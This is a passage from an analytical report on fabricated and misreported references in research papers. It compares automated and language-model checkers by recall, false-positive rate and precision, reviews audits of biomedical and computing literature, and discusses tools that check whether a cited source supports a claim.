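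Twelve language models first judged the references from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest false-positive rate, at 5%, but caught fewer than half of the faulty references. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest, at 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance, catching about 91% of the faulty references with false-positive rates of 15% and 16%. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may do better.

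Access to databases raised recall but did not reduce false alarms. When GPT-5.1 could make up to five lookups per reference, its recall rose from 84% to 97% and its false-positive rate from 41% to 48%. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although every database lacks some real papers.

Kim and colleagues isolated this effect with a simple program that searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for each title. They applied three rules to the same search results:

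| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 84% | 73% |
| Flag if fewer than half have it | 42% | 20% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25% | 5% |

The strictest rule has low recall because many faulty references combine a real title with other wrong details, which a title search cannot detect. The remedy is to call a work missing only when the databases agree, and to compare the other fields when a record is found. Kim and colleagues' checker, bibtex-updater, works this way and reached 82% recall with a 5.1% false-positive rate. When they passed only its undecided cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6, recall rose to 99% and the false-positive rate fell to 3.7%. They treat these results as an upper bound because they developed the checker alongside the test.

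Recent papers cause further false alarms. A model working from memory cannot recognise a paper published after its training data ends, and many models flag unfamiliar papers as fake. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose to 76% on references to papers from 2024 and 2025. The two Claude models' rates stayed nearly constant, but their training data was also the most recent and may have included more of the papers.

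False-positive rates also vary with the date, the prompt and the type of publication. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of the sound references in May 2026 and 15% in September, a change that Kim and colleagues attribute to drift in the hosted service. In a smaller experiment, rewording the prompt moved a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1 combined with bibtex-updater flagged 47% of the sound machine-learning references but 4.5% of the sound ones in a collection of well-indexed journal articles. A journal should therefore measure a checker's false-positive rate on its own past papers before relying on a published figure.

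Even the ranking of the tools depends on what counts as a fault. If a real work cited with wrong details does not count as a hallucination, bibtex-updater alone ranks above bibtex-updater combined with Claude.

### Why most flags are false alarms

The tests above contain a far higher share of faulty references than a normal manuscript. About a third of the references in Badalova and Mayr's documents were problematic, and 14% of those in CiteAudit's collection were faulty. Badalova and Mayr quote estimated fabrication rates for 2025 of 0.21% to 0.39% in three large collections of papers and 1.91% in a fourth.

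Suppose that a publisher checks 10,000 references, of which 30 (0.3%) are fabricated. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the base rate, then:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

At the rates measured in the independent comparison, RefChecker would flag about 29 of the 30 fabricated references (30 × 32/33) and about 5,055 of the 9,970 others (9,970 × 36/71). The table gives the same calculation for several checkers, using the rates from the tests described above.

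| Checker | Fabricated references flagged (of 30) | Other references flagged (of 9,970) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 29 | 5,055 | 0.6% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 16 | 2,808 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 27 | 1,605 | 1.7% |
| CiteAudit | 29 | 514 | 5.3% |
| bibtex-updater with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 369 | 7.5% |

CiteAudit's earlier figures would give 30 true flags and about 345 false ones, a precision of 8%. These are all rough estimates because the tests counted metadata errors as faults too. Some flags on the other 9,970 references would point to wrong details that an author should correct, even though the cited works exist.

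The same checker can therefore have high precision in one setting and low precision in another. CiteAudit's precision was 75% on its developers' own collection. With the same recall and false-positive rate, it would be 95% on a test in which half of the references were faulty, and about 5% at the base rate of 0.3% here. To make even half of its flags correct at that base rate, a checker with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.3%, far below any in the table.

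CiteVerifier has shown this drop in practice. On reference lists written by language models, where about half the references were fabricated, 98% of a sample of its flags were correct. On 2.2 million references from published papers, Xu and colleagues confirmed only 739 of its 2,530 flags (29%) as invalid references, even though its false-positive rate was only about 0.08% after they had filtered out extraction errors. CiteVerifier keeps this rate low partly by checking only titles and accepting matches from many sources.

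Its recall on published papers is much less certain. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references it had accepted and found no invalid ones. But if 0.7% of the accepted references were invalid, a sample of 400 would still contain none about 6% of the time. Across 2.2 million references, that rate would mean roughly 15,000 missed invalid references. Because invalid references are so rare among those accepted, estimating recall well requires a very large random sample of them.

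A checker with a precision of 5% can still save much work. In the example, someone using CiteAudit would examine about 543 references instead of 10,000 and would find 29 of the 30 fabrications. The published papers in Xu and colleagues' study averaged 39 references each, so 10,000 references correspond to about 256 papers, and CiteAudit would raise about two false flags per paper and RefChecker about 20. An author can resolve two flags in minutes before submitting. A conference that automatically rejected papers because of such flags would mostly reject papers by honest authors, so a person has to look for the cited work before anyone acts on a flag.

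### How a rate of 17% became 0.14%

False flags can also distort estimates of how common fabrication is. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no traceable work, and interpreted this as evidence of widespread hallucination. After a reader asked how the figure related to the paper's own breakdown of errors, İlter re-examined the audit and, in a correction published in November, reported 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%.

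The first audit extracted 5,514 citations from PDFs and classed 939 as "phantoms". Of these, 737 were supposed syntax errors, which came largely from damage to the extracted text, such as lost spaces. Another 154 were supposedly broken links. In 116 of those, the program had joined the words after a DOI to the DOI, and in 33 it had cut the identifier short, for example to "10.48550/ar". The audit labelled the remaining 48 citations "ghosts".

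İlter traced all 939 back to the LaTeX source files of the papers:

| What the 939 "phantoms" were | Number |
|---|---|
| Real works that the new program confirmed | 652 |
| Real works with a faulty identifier, web pages and similar sources, or references that the new program could not check | 42 |
| References that needed review by hand, none of them fabricated | 37 |
| Text with no corresponding reference, probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines | 208 |

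None of the first audit's 939 flags pointed to a fabricated reference, so its precision was zero. Its recall was also zero because it missed all 13 fabrications, including nine in papers from which it had extracted no references.

Two other mistakes made the original conclusion look stronger. İlter had described the papers as spanning 16 months and inferred a stable long-term rate, but they covered about four and a half months. He also called 17.0% a lower bound in the first version, reasoning that some unclassified citations were probably phantoms too. The correction treats that figure as the rate at which a faulty program raised flags.

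The source files yielded 9,281 references. İlter set aside 269 that were web pages, software or similar material, or that the program could not check. The program confirmed 8,645 of the rest and found 41 real works with faulty identifiers, which left 326 for a second search and a manual review. These included the 13 fabrications, 208 real works cited correctly or under an earlier title, 18 real works with damaged entries, and 79 more web pages, reports and similar sources. Four others had altered details, and four remained unresolved.

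The improved program was still poor at picking out the fabrications. Its strongest suspects were 49 references that it failed to find or whose identifiers led to different works, but these included only five of the 13 fabrications. It classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones.

Comparing the authors helped less than expected. Nine of the 13 fabrications were chimeric, and the automated comparison caught only two of those nine, mainly because a search for an altered title often failed to find the genuine paper. For example, one fabrication in the audit cites "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling", but the real REPE paper's title begins "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners", so a search for the invented title may not find it. The comparison also put 65 other references in the same suspect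 group, most of them real.

The 0.14% rate is probably an underestimate. İlter's program compared authors only in the 326 doubtful cases, so a reference with an exact real title and invented authors could pass the first stage. Similar references occur among the NeurIPS fabrications that Neralla and colleagues tested, where the 28 that their checker labelled "partial" had an average similarity of 94 for titles and 8 for authors. Also, no second person checked İlter's verdicts, which an AI assistant had helped to prepare. Still, neither problem could plausibly bring the rate near 17%.

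The fabrications were also concentrated in a few papers. Of the 50 papers, 46 contained none, while one contained seven and another contained four. About 2% of the references in each of these two papers were fabricated. At that base rate, a checker with CiteAudit's current error rates would have a precision of about 28% instead of 5%. Once a person has confirmed one fabricated reference in a manuscript, its remaining flags therefore deserve much more attention.

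## What audits of published papers have found

Several research groups have run reference checkers over thousands or millions of published papers to measure how common fabricated references are. For 2025, their figures range from one in 458 biomedical papers to about one in 20 papers at two computing conferences. The figures differ mostly because the groups counted different things and handled false flags differently. The groups agree much more closely on the trend, which has been steeply upward since about 2024.

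### Biomedical papers

Columbia University researchers built the identifier-based checker described earlier to audit biomedical papers. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, reports the results for PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles. The audit covered the 2,471,758 papers in the archive's open-access section from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. These papers contained 125.6 million references, but the program checked only the 97.1 million (77%) that had a PubMed identifier.

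Before the final database search, a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed flags that looked like abbreviated titles or other formatting differences. The program classed 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated, but people did not confirm each one. Three reviewers judged a sample of 500 entries without seeing the program's classifications. This gave a precision of 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 are probably false flags. Agreement among the reviewers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

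In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and among papers from early 2026 (up to 18 February) it reached one in 277, about ten times the 2023 rate. News reports often give a twelvefold rise, but Tay notes that this figure measures fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

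According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, though in one paper 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated. Review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers by February 2026, but many of these papers were only months old, and publishers may not have known about the references before the audit.

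The count of 4,046 is almost certainly far too low. A work that does not exist has no PubMed identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried the identifier of another article. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch report argues that authors rarely supply these identifiers, and that publishers or the archive probably add most of them with software that looks for the closest record. If so, a fabricated reference that resembled no real article would usually have no identifier, and the program would have skipped it. Topaz and colleagues did not estimate recall, and Practical Neurology reports that they acknowledge this limitation.

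### Counting only the excess over a baseline

Zhenyue Zhao, Yin and four colleagues used a different method to reach the estimate of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025. They measured how often references could not be matched to a real work before language models came into wide use, and counted only the increase since then. They did not try to decide which individual references were fabricated.

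One audit covered 111 million references from four collections, including bioRxiv, a preprint server for the life sciences, and SSRN, a preprint server mainly for the social sciences and law.

| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
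| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describe the matching in three steps:

1. They dropped references without a title, 18.2% of the total, and searched a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the rest. Two titles matched if they differed by at most three single-character edits, if one began or ended with the other, or if the insertions and deletions separating them came to no more than a tenth of their combined length. This step matched 95.1% of the references.
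2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that did not cite academic work, such as news articles, and extracted the remaining titles again. After another search, 1.54% were still unmatched.
3. They looked for these in Google Scholar. They accepted a full record of the paper, a citation-only record with at least three citations, or a title that appeared in at least three records. The minimum of three keeps a fabricated reference from passing just because Google Scholar has indexed the paper that contains it.

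Some references that remain unmatched after these steps cite real works. The share of unmatched references was roughly constant in all four collections until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues treat this constant share as their method's ordinary error rate.

Suppose 0.3% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 0.7% in August 2025. Of a million references in August 2025, 7,000 would be unmatched. The method would attribute 3,000 of them to ordinary error and count the other 4,000 as fabricated, without identifying which references were fabricated.

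Simple subtraction could mislead if authors had started to cite more work from poorly indexed journals. The team therefore fitted a regression, in which *U* is 1 for an unmatched reference and 0 for a matched one:

*U* = α + ε<sub>t</sub> + γ<sub>v</sub> + η

Each cited journal or conference *v* has its own constant, γ<sub>v</sub>, which adjusts for how hard its papers usually are to match. The month's effect, ε<sub>t</sub>, is the change in the unmatched share since November 2022, α is a constant, and η is the remaining error. Multiplying ε<sub>t</sub> by the number of references in that month gives the estimated number of fabrications.

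The annual figure also depends on a projection, because the data end in August 2025 and the team extended a fitted exponential curve to December. Since the curve rises, those four months make up more than a third of the total. PubMed Central accounts for almost two thirds of the August figure, with a count of 8,140. The team must have scaled that count up from its 10% sample, because 8,140 is 0.27% of about 3 million references, roughly a month's worth for the whole archive.

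The main assumption is that the ordinary error rate has not changed since 2022. To test it, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. The share they judged nonexistent broadly agreed with the share the method predicted. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so the test rules out a large error but not a moderate one. Delays in indexing new work could bias the results by making recent references harder to match, although the Google Scholar search should find most of them.

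Other biases make the estimate too low. The method accepts a real title with invented authors, and it subtracts any fabrications that paper mills were already producing before 2022. For PubMed Central, the team also excluded references to journals that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, which removes invented journals along with obscure foreign ones. I expect the true number to be higher than 146,932, because the known omissions are larger than the plausible overcounts.

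### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators and screening software turn away submissions that look unsuitable. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected since January 2022. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of all the nonexistent citations were in manuscripts that passed moderation. arXiv does not set out to check reference lists, and moderators may see only a title and abstract, so the figure shows how many fabrications get through a general quality screen.

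The team also checked whether fabricated references in preprints remained after publication. Of the 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with at least one unmatched reference, 3,992 had appeared in a journal or conference by December 2025, and the team could compare 2,241 of these with the published version in PubMed Central. After allowing for ordinary matching errors, it estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references in the preprints were still in the published versions. The comparison leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so it does not measure how many fabricated references journals keep out by rejecting papers.

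Among journals in PubMed Central, the least-cited tenth had a clearly higher rate of fabricated references than the rest, and the most-cited tenth had a clearly lower one. Between these extremes, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

### Computing conferences

Xu and colleagues used CiteVerifier to check references in 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at eight AI and computer security conferences. The tool flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen research assistants reviewed them in about a month and confirmed that 739 were invalid. They could not trace 603 of these, and the other 136 cited real works with seriously wrong details.

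The invalid references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07%. The yearly share stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. If we treat the 2020–2024 average of 0.89% as a baseline, as Zhao and colleagues do with unmatched references, the excess in 2025 is 0.72 percentage points, or about 105 of that year's 14,607 papers. More than half of the affected papers in 2025 would then reflect the kinds of errors that were already common.

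Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a much sharper change in research on language technology. They examined all 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences in 2024 and 2025, including workshops. They considered only references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, and flagged a title if no database record matched it with a similarity of at least 0.9. They checked the flagged references by hand, stopping at the first confirmed fabrication in each paper. They counted a reference as fabricated if they found no corresponding work, or if a similar work existed but at least two key details, such as the title and authors, matched no reliable source.

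This produced 20 affected papers in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, the share was 3.7%. The hand check also shows how the number of flags in a paper changes their meaning:

| Flagged references in a paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
| 2 | 526 | 76 (14%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| 4 | 28 | 17 (61%) |
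| 5 or more | 49 | 42 (86%) |

When a paper had only one flag, it was usually an extraction or matching error, but such errors rarely explained five or more flags in the same paper. However, an organiser who investigated only papers with at least three flags would have missed two thirds of the affected papers.

GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 cases that a person confirmed. These are references that show typical signs of AI, including invented authors, combined titles and added or missing co-authors, but not spelling mistakes or dead links. GPTZero's page gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) also counts 53, which is 1.1% of the papers scanned. One paper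 contains 13 of the 100 cases.

These figures are a minimum, because Shmatko and colleagues say they found hundreds of fabricated references in total. They also say their tool catches 99% of flawed citations, but in the CiteAudit developers' tests it caught only about 72%. The company had earlier reported 50 fabricated references in papers under review for ICLR 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. The conference may have rejected some of those papers, so that count does not belong in a comparison of published papers.

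*Testing Our Foundations*, an audit of computing-education papers, drew on 113,588 references from 5,225 papers published since 2021. The researchers searched by hand for 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 fabrications in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. Thirteen were wholly invented, and 17 combined a real title with a partly or entirely false author list. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's largest conference, the number of fabrications rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers were affected. Among references that matched no ACM paper, the researchers investigated only those that appeared to cite a computing-education venue, so they would have missed most fabrications that named a journal in another field.

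Russinovich and colleagues found the highest rate when they ran RefChecker on accepted papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and USENIX Security. In 2025, roughly one paper in twenty at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two "likely hallucinated" references, a category that includes references with substantially wrong author lists. Some papers had five or more, and award-winning papers were among those affected.

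### Why the figures differ

The rates are hard to compare directly, because the groups used different units as well as different definitions.

| Audit | What counted | How the group decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Nonexistent works, if the reference had a PubMed identifier | Program, with a sample checked by people | 0.22% of biomedical papers in 2025 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Nonexistent titles | Statistical excess | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025 |
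| Xu and colleagues | Untraceable works and seriously wrong titles | People checked every flag | 1.61% of papers at eight conferences in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Untraceable works, or at least two wrong key details | People checked flags in every suspect paper | 2.59% of papers at three conferences in 2025 |
| Shmatko and colleagues | References with typical signs of AI | People confirmed the published cases | 1.1% of NeurIPS papers in 2025 |
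| *Testing Our Foundations* | References with no matching work and demonstrably false details | People checked every candidate | 2.3% of SIGCSE symposium papers in 2026 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists | Program, including a web search | About 5% of papers at two conferences in 2025, with at least two cases each |

The percentage of papers with fabricated references can be much higher than the percentage of references that are fabricated. The arXiv papers in Zhao and colleagues' audit have about 30 references each, so a rate of 0.39% of references means roughly 12 fabricated references per 100 papers. If these were spread evenly, more than a tenth of papers would contain one. İlter's corrected rate for AI surveys is 0.14% of references, which corresponds to four affected papers out of 50.

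The two biomedical estimates differ by far more than their units can explain. The open-access section of PubMed Central gained about 66,000 papers a month during the *Lancet* audit. At the rate Topaz and colleagues found for late 2025, a month's papers would contain about 340 fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for August 2025, or 24 times as many. The most likely reason is that the *Lancet* audit required references to have an identifier, which excluded most references to works with no record anywhere. Zhao and colleagues' figure is probably much closer to the true total, but only the *Lancet* method produces a list of references that a publisher could investigate.

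GPTZero listed 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, whereas at the rate Russinovich and colleagues found, about 265 would have at least two bad references. Because GPTZero also counts invented authors, wrong author lists explain less of this gap than they otherwise would. A more important difference is that GPTZero published only a selection of confirmed cases, while Russinovich and colleagues report their program's results for whole proceedings.

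Author lists matter more in the comparison with Xu and colleagues, who checked only titles and found 11 affected papers among 1,915 at USENIX Security over six years. A rate of one in twenty would mean about 22 papers in 2025 alone. But counting author errors can also include ordinary mistakes. In the computing-education audit, 225 references had mismatched authors, most often because a name was missing, and the researchers judged at most 17 of these references to be fabricated. RefChecker's restriction to "substantial" mismatches should exclude many such cases, though probably not all.

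The one-in-twenty figure is also very sensitive to false flags. If each paper has 39 references and the checker wrongly flags 0.9% of sound references at random, about 5% of papers will have at least two false flags even if no reference is fabricated. RefChecker's false-positive rate in the small independent test was far higher than that, although the test used a broader definition of a fault. The rise that Russinovich and colleagues observed after ChatGPT's release is more trustworthy than the one-in-twenty figure, because a constant false-positive rate could not produce it.

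The hand-checked audits suggest that at least 1% to 3% of peer-reviewed computing papers from 2025 contain a fabricated or seriously wrong reference. The true share may well be higher, because all the auditing groups could confirm only errors that their programs had flagged.

### What caused the rise

The timing points strongly to language models. The four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied cover different fields and store their references in different formats, yet in all four the unmatched share was stable before ChatGPT and rose most steeply from mid-2024. The computing-education researchers found no confirmed fabrications in papers from 2021 to 2024. Carelessness and pressure to publish existed throughout this period, so they cannot explain the change alone.

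Zhao and colleagues also ran an AI-text detector, Pangram, on about 127,000 arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more AI-assisted writing had more fabricated references, with a correlation of 0.44, and the same pattern held for individual papers. A second detection method gave a correlation of 0.36 across subfields. This evidence is supportive but not conclusive, because an author may use AI to polish an abstract and still compile the references by hand.

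Papers with fabricated references tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, and small teams had higher fabrication rates than large ones. Newcomers may be more likely to use AI for references, less able to recognise a false one, or both.

The share of arXiv papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. Wholly machine-written papers therefore do not account for most of the increase. The pattern suggests that authors mostly accept a few bad references among many good ones.

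Some entries leave little doubt about their origin. GPTZero's list includes works by "Firstname Lastname and Others" and arXiv numbers ending in "XXXX", which look like unfilled templates. But in most cases an auditor sees only the finished reference. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent ACL 2024 paper listed in Google Scholar, from which an author could have imported the reference without using AI. Topaz and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether fabricated references came from uncritical use of AI or from paper mills or deliberate misconduct.

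Even when a language model did produce the error, the author may have had a real paper in mind. After GPTZero published its list, one team with a paper at NeurIPS said that its reference to "Mineclip" should have been to "Mine your own view", a real paper with the same first author. In a statement quoted in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), the NeurIPS organisers had similarly noted that authors may give a model a partial description of a work and ask it to produce the formatted entry. Such an author may have read the source, while another may have asked the model to find support for a sentence already written. The audits cannot distinguish these cases, although the second casts much more doubt on the paper's argument.

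The audits also do not measure how much the fabricated references mattered. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, criticised the *Lancet* audit in the Retraction Watch report for not separating references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones. Removing an invented reference from an introduction may not affect a paper's conclusions, but a review that counts an invented trial as evidence could reach the wrong conclusion.

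Finally, the audits cover papers written with older models. The *Lancet* data end in February 2026 and Zhao and colleagues' in August 2025, before the release of the models that rarely invented sources in the September 2026 re-test. Fabrication may therefore already be falling among authors who use the newest models, but checking this will require audits of papers from late 2026 and 2027.

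## Checking whether a cited source supports the statement

Authors misreport real sources far more often than they cite nonexistent ones. People who check medical articles against their cited sources find errors in about 17% of the statements, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated the rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers at 0.27%. A support check tries to detect misreported sources automatically.

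Checking support is harder than checking that a source exists because the program needs the source's text, and it has to find the relevant part and determine whether it agrees with the statement. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that a source can support a claim without being good enough to rely on, as when an author accurately reports a badly designed trial.

### How often authors misreport their sources

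Medical researchers call any statement attributed to a source a "quotation", even if it does not repeat the source's words. A major quotation error seriously misrepresents the source, while a minor one might be a slightly wrong incidence rate. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong, with major errors in 11.9% of quotations and minor errors in 11.5%. An updated analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. It estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong, with major errors in 8.0% and minor errors in 7.8%.

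The estimated rate of quotation errors has fallen since 2015 because the method changed, not because authors became more careful. Many of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, while the new method divides it by the number of quotations. Articles cite each reference 1.56 times on average, so 25 errors in an article with 100 references give a rate of 25% by the old method and 16% by the new one. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the original 28 studies, the rate was 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) had already reported the same effect, with 14.5% of quotations wrong but 24.1 errors per 100 references.

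The true rate of quotation errors may be somewhat higher than 16.9%. The average rate was 12.7% in the 22 studies for which Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations, and 21.5% in the other 24. Rates also varied widely between studies. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so they provide almost no evidence about text written with language models.

In a 2020 study of psychiatric articles, Baethge rated 21% of the wrong quotations as highly important to the article's message, 74% as moderately important and only 5% as negligible.

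### Finding the claim

RefVerifier (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) is a prototype that performs a complete support check for peer reviewers. The paper reports separate tests of most steps, so readers can see where errors arise.

The program first looks for citation markers such as "[12]" or "(Smith et al., 2020)". This step is nearly solved for clean text. Among 1,703 sentences from a public dataset, RefVerifier found all 578 that contained citations and wrongly picked out 12 others. In the PDFs of ten arXiv papers, it found 93% of the citations.

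It is harder to decide which words a reference is meant to support. A sentence may cite one source for one system's accuracy and another for a second system's speed. RefVerifier therefore uses a language model to match each reference to its part of the sentence, add neighbouring sentences that continue the same point, and replace pronouns with what they refer to. In a test on eight manuscripts, it attributed 86% of the claims correctly. Reviewers who tried it complained that some claims included unrelated earlier sentences.

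SemanticCite, an open-source checker (Haan, 2025), also removes the names of the cited authors. "Smith et al. (2020) found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%" becomes a plain statement about exercise. This is easier to compare with the source, but the checker no longer tests whether Smith et al. made the finding. If their paper is a review that mentions the 30% figure from somebody else's trial, the plain statement still matches the text. Many medical researchers count this as an error, called a secondary quotation, and Baethge and Jergas put its frequency at 5.3%. A checker that drops the attribution will probably miss most of these cases.

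### Getting the source's text

The biggest practical obstacle is getting the full text of cited sources. Mocan and colleagues tried to download it for 992 references from 23 papers and succeeded for 57.6%.

| Field | References | Full text found |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 275 | 86% |
| Physics | 119 | 86% |
| Mathematics | 140 | 52% |
| Biomedicine | 458 | 35% |

More than half of the sources that RefVerifier failed to find had no free copy on the web. Another 27% had a free copy that it missed. RefVerifier found 90% of the sources from 2020 to 2022 but only 45% of those from before 2015. About 7% of the files it downloaded were not the cited work.

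A program should give no verdict when the source text is missing, but it does not always detect that text is missing. For some paywalled papers, RefVerifier retrieved only the freely visible opening pages. It did not find the evidence there and reported that the source did not support the claim, which an author would see as a false accusation.

SemanticCite uses the abstract when it cannot get the full paper. The abstract can help check a claim about the main result, but abstracts rarely mention a study's limitations or secondary findings. The program may therefore find no support for an accurate statement about a detail, or accept an overstated claim because the necessary caveat appears only in the full paper.

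### Judging a source from the papers that cite it

BibAgent, a system that Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BibAgent*, describe, tries to check paywalled sources without reading them. It collects freely available papers that cite the same source and extracts what each one says about it. It then groups these descriptions by topic and writes one summary statement for each group. A language model decides whether each statement supports the claim (a vote of +1), contradicts it (−1) or is irrelevant (0). The program adds up the weighted votes:

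*V* = Σ *v*<sub>j</sub> *γ*<sub>j</sub>

Here *v*<sub>j</sub> is the vote of statement *j* and *γ*<sub>j</sub> is its weight, which depends on how often the papers behind it are cited and on the standing of their journals. The weights add up to 1. BibAgent treats the citation as supported if *V* is above 0.3 and as wrong if *V* is below −0.3. It gives no verdict if *V* is between these values or if fewer than six papers are available.

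The formula works poorly for a paper's less famous findings. Suppose that statements on the claim's topic carry a quarter of the total weight and all contradict the claim. The other statements contribute nothing, so *V* is −0.25 and the program gives no verdict despite unanimous evidence.

A more basic weakness is that other authors may also have misread the source. Mocan and colleagues mention a 2009 study by Greenberg, who traced how an unfounded claim about muscle damage gained authority through repetition in a network of 242 papers. BibAgent would tend to confirm such a claim. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reproduce shared misconceptions, so its verdicts are best treated as a reason to obtain the source.

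### Finding the relevant passage

A paper may contain several hundred sentences, but only two or three matter to the claim. Most systems search for them in stages. SemanticCite cuts the source into overlapping pieces of 512 characters and selects the 15 whose embeddings are closest to that of the claim. It selects another 15 with BM25, a formula that scores shared keywords and gives rare words more weight. A slower model then scores each piece together with the claim, and SemanticCite keeps the best three. The final verdict is based on at most 1,536 characters, or roughly 250 words.

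Searching a whole paper is much less reliable than searching an abstract. In tests by Mocan and colleagues, a language model that read the full text included the right passage among its top three for 98% of claims about abstracts but only 68% of claims about complete papers. For complete papers, a search by embeddings alone placed the right passage in its top three for 52% of claims and in its top ten for 75%. Adding a strong reranking model, which reorders the results, raised the top-three figure to 69%. These figures come from small samples of 64 and 65 claims.

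A program can confirm a claim by finding one supporting passage in the cited paper, but to show that the paper never addresses the claim, it has to rule out every passage. Missing a passage therefore does more harm when the citation is sound, because the program cannot then distinguish a well-supported statement from an invented one.

*RefLens* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by giving a language model the entire source and asking it to copy out the passages that support or contradict the claim. The paper argues that exact quotations reduce the risk of hallucinated evidence. They do make the output easy to audit, because a text search can confirm that a passage appears in the source. But the model may still overlook a caveat several pages later, as RefVerifier's 68% suggests, since that system now also reads the full text.

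### Deciding whether the passage supports the claim

Once the program has a claim and a few passages, it has to choose a verdict. This is a form of *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. BibAgent first uses a small model trained for this task, and stops if that model is more than 90% confident that a passage implies or contradicts the claim. Otherwise it runs a larger model several times and reports the majority verdict if at least 60% of the answers agree.

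A real example shows why the choice of categories matters. Baethge and Jergas quote it from a 1985 study by De Lacey and colleagues:

| Citing article | Source | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "42 patients" | "42 abscesses in 40 patients" | Minor error |

A search would find this passage easily because the texts share a number and a key word. The same overlap could lead a model to accept the claim without detecting that the author has mistaken the number of abscesses for the number of patients. RefVerifier and SemanticCite both have a category for partial support, which would fit this case. But *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) uses a prompt with only two scores. A claim gets 0 if the source contradicts it, does not mention it or leaves it unverifiable, so an error of two patients would probably get the same score as an invented finding, although an editor would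 want to treat them very differently.

De Lacey and colleagues also found a more serious case, in which an article stated that short-term memory remains intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. They judged this a major error. RefVerifier uses "not supported" for claims that the source contradicts, so it would probably label this citation "not enough information". A busy reviewer might skip the citation because that label sounds like a failure of the tool. SemanticCite's "unsupported" category includes claims that are absent from the source, which seems the better design.

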